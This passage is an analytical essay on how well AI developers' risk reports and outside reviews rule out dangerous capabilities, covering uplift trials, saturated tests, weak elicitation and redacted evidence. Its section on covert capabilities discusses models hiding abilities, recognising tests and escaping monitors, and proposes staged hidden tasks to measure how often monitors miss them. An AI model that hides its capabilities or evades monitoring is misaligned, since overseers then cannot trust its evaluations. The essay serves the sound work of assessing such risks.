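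Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The laboratory equivalent is a negative result from a test with an unknown detection limit. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

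Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from the internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated Anthropic's promise of wider access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change while it reviewed the text.

Anthropic acknowledges several limitations of its case, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may change suddenly as they grow, and may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Any of these could cause the tests to miss a capability, and an assessor would need to know how often that happens.

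Staged attempts could supply part of the answer. Anthropic could train models to carry out a harmless hidden task during ordinary work, confirm from their actions that they can do it, and count how many attempts its monitors catch. The models would have to be good at hiding, because a monitor that catches clumsy attempts might miss skillful ones. The August report includes evaluations of the company's automated monitoring, so an assessor should check whether it gives such a count and how closely any staged attempts resemble what a capable model would try.

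A claim of low risk that depends on limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is consistent with the October review, because an early warning should come before the danger, but it suggests that the margin was shrinking. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had become less sure of its rating for automated research because its best task-based tests had saturated. A saturated test can no longer give a negative result, so Anthropic would have to find new tests as the question became more urgent.

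### When reports do not explain their conclusions

In 2025, Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic, mainly because the companies published test results and concluded that their models were safe, but usually did not explain how the results supported that conclusion.

In its report on o3, OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so had not reached its High threshold. It gave the results of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. Stein-Perlman argues that these results seem to suggest a dangerous capability and certainly do not rule one out. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

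Applying the five questions shows that OpenAI had described a level but had not connected it to any score. The experts could have served as known positives for the knowledge the tests covered, but a model that outscores them has tested positive for that knowledge. If OpenAI believed that novices would still fail because they lacked practical skill, its negative claim depended on that belief, which needed its own evidence.

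Stein-Perlman's other complaint is weak elicitation, which outsiders can usually detect only by accident. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. An outsider who saw only the lower score in either case would have had little reason to suspect that a higher one was possible.

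Readers of the post disagreed about its implications. One defended high thresholds, arguing that models do better on current tests than in real work because the tests don't require long memory or continuous learning. If so, a high score is weak evidence of danger, and poor elicitation matters less. That may be true, but it only addresses false positives, and a higher threshold would also miss more models that are dangerous.

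Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. A regulator could decide this, at least for the false-negative rate. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much the problem mattered, because companies' evaluation results seemed unlikely to change their decisions much.

A year later, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI were still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort on verifying claims and more on producing evidence, and to publish enough of it for readers to reach their own conclusions. Publication would also let companies learn from each other's methods, and would expose evaluators who were too friendly to the companies they reviewed.

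Published claims are hard to check because the best evidence is often confidential. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious argument, since publishing the details of faster research methods could add to the risk being assessed. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

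The results of a validation study would be easier to publish than the tasks and training methods behind it, because a statement such as "The suite flagged 11 of 12 known positives, all trained separately from the model under test" gives competitors almost no help in building a better model. A developer could keep the tasks and methods confidential and let an outside evaluator confirm the count.

### The three cases compared

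| Question | Biological weapons, May 2025 | Automated research, February 2026 | Covert capabilities, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic state a level? | Yes for ASL-3: 2.8 times the control group's score in one trial | Yes, an entry-level researcher, but this leaves out faster research without full automation | Only in words: "strong" capabilities |
| Did it use known positives? | None in the uplift trial | None, although it employs entry-level researchers | No detection count behind METR's agreement |
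| Can an assessor find a miss rate? | Only for chance variation in the uplift trial | No | No, and METR doubted that the methods would detect a higher risk |
| How many independent trials? | One uplift trial, with no number of participants in the February summary | One model, judged by 16 colleagues | The case is a chain of eight claims, not a series of trials |
| Did it check for causes of misses? | Yes for refusals and single attempts | Partly: the survey allowed for better tools, but nobody tested the respondents' judgment | Partly: it listed causes as limitations, and METR thought its monitoring was weak |

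The three cases are weakest in the rows for known positives and miss rates. An assessor cannot tell from any of them how often the whole procedure would have missed a model that had the capability. The uplift trial comes closest, but its calculation covers only chance variation in the scores.

The evidence also became harder to check as more came to depend on it. In May 2025, Anthropic had a numerical threshold and applied strict safeguards to the model that came close to it. In February 2026, it relied on staff opinion after the model had passed the rule-out mark on a test. By August, limited capabilities were the main reason for METR's agreement, and the claim that they were limited did not include a number.

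The conclusions may still be correct. METR agreed with the ratings in both 2026 cases, and the uplift trial supports the decision on Sonnet 4 if its threshold was sensible. But METR needed outside evidence to agree in the February case, and offered only a best guess in the August one. An assessor who had only the two 2026 reports should write "no conclusion" for both.

Anthropic could have improved the tests in the first two cases at modest cost by giving them to people who already had the skill. The results would show whether the pass marks were set correctly, though not how often the tests miss a capable model. The third case is harder because no person can stand in for a model that hides what it can do, so Anthropic would have to build its known positives.
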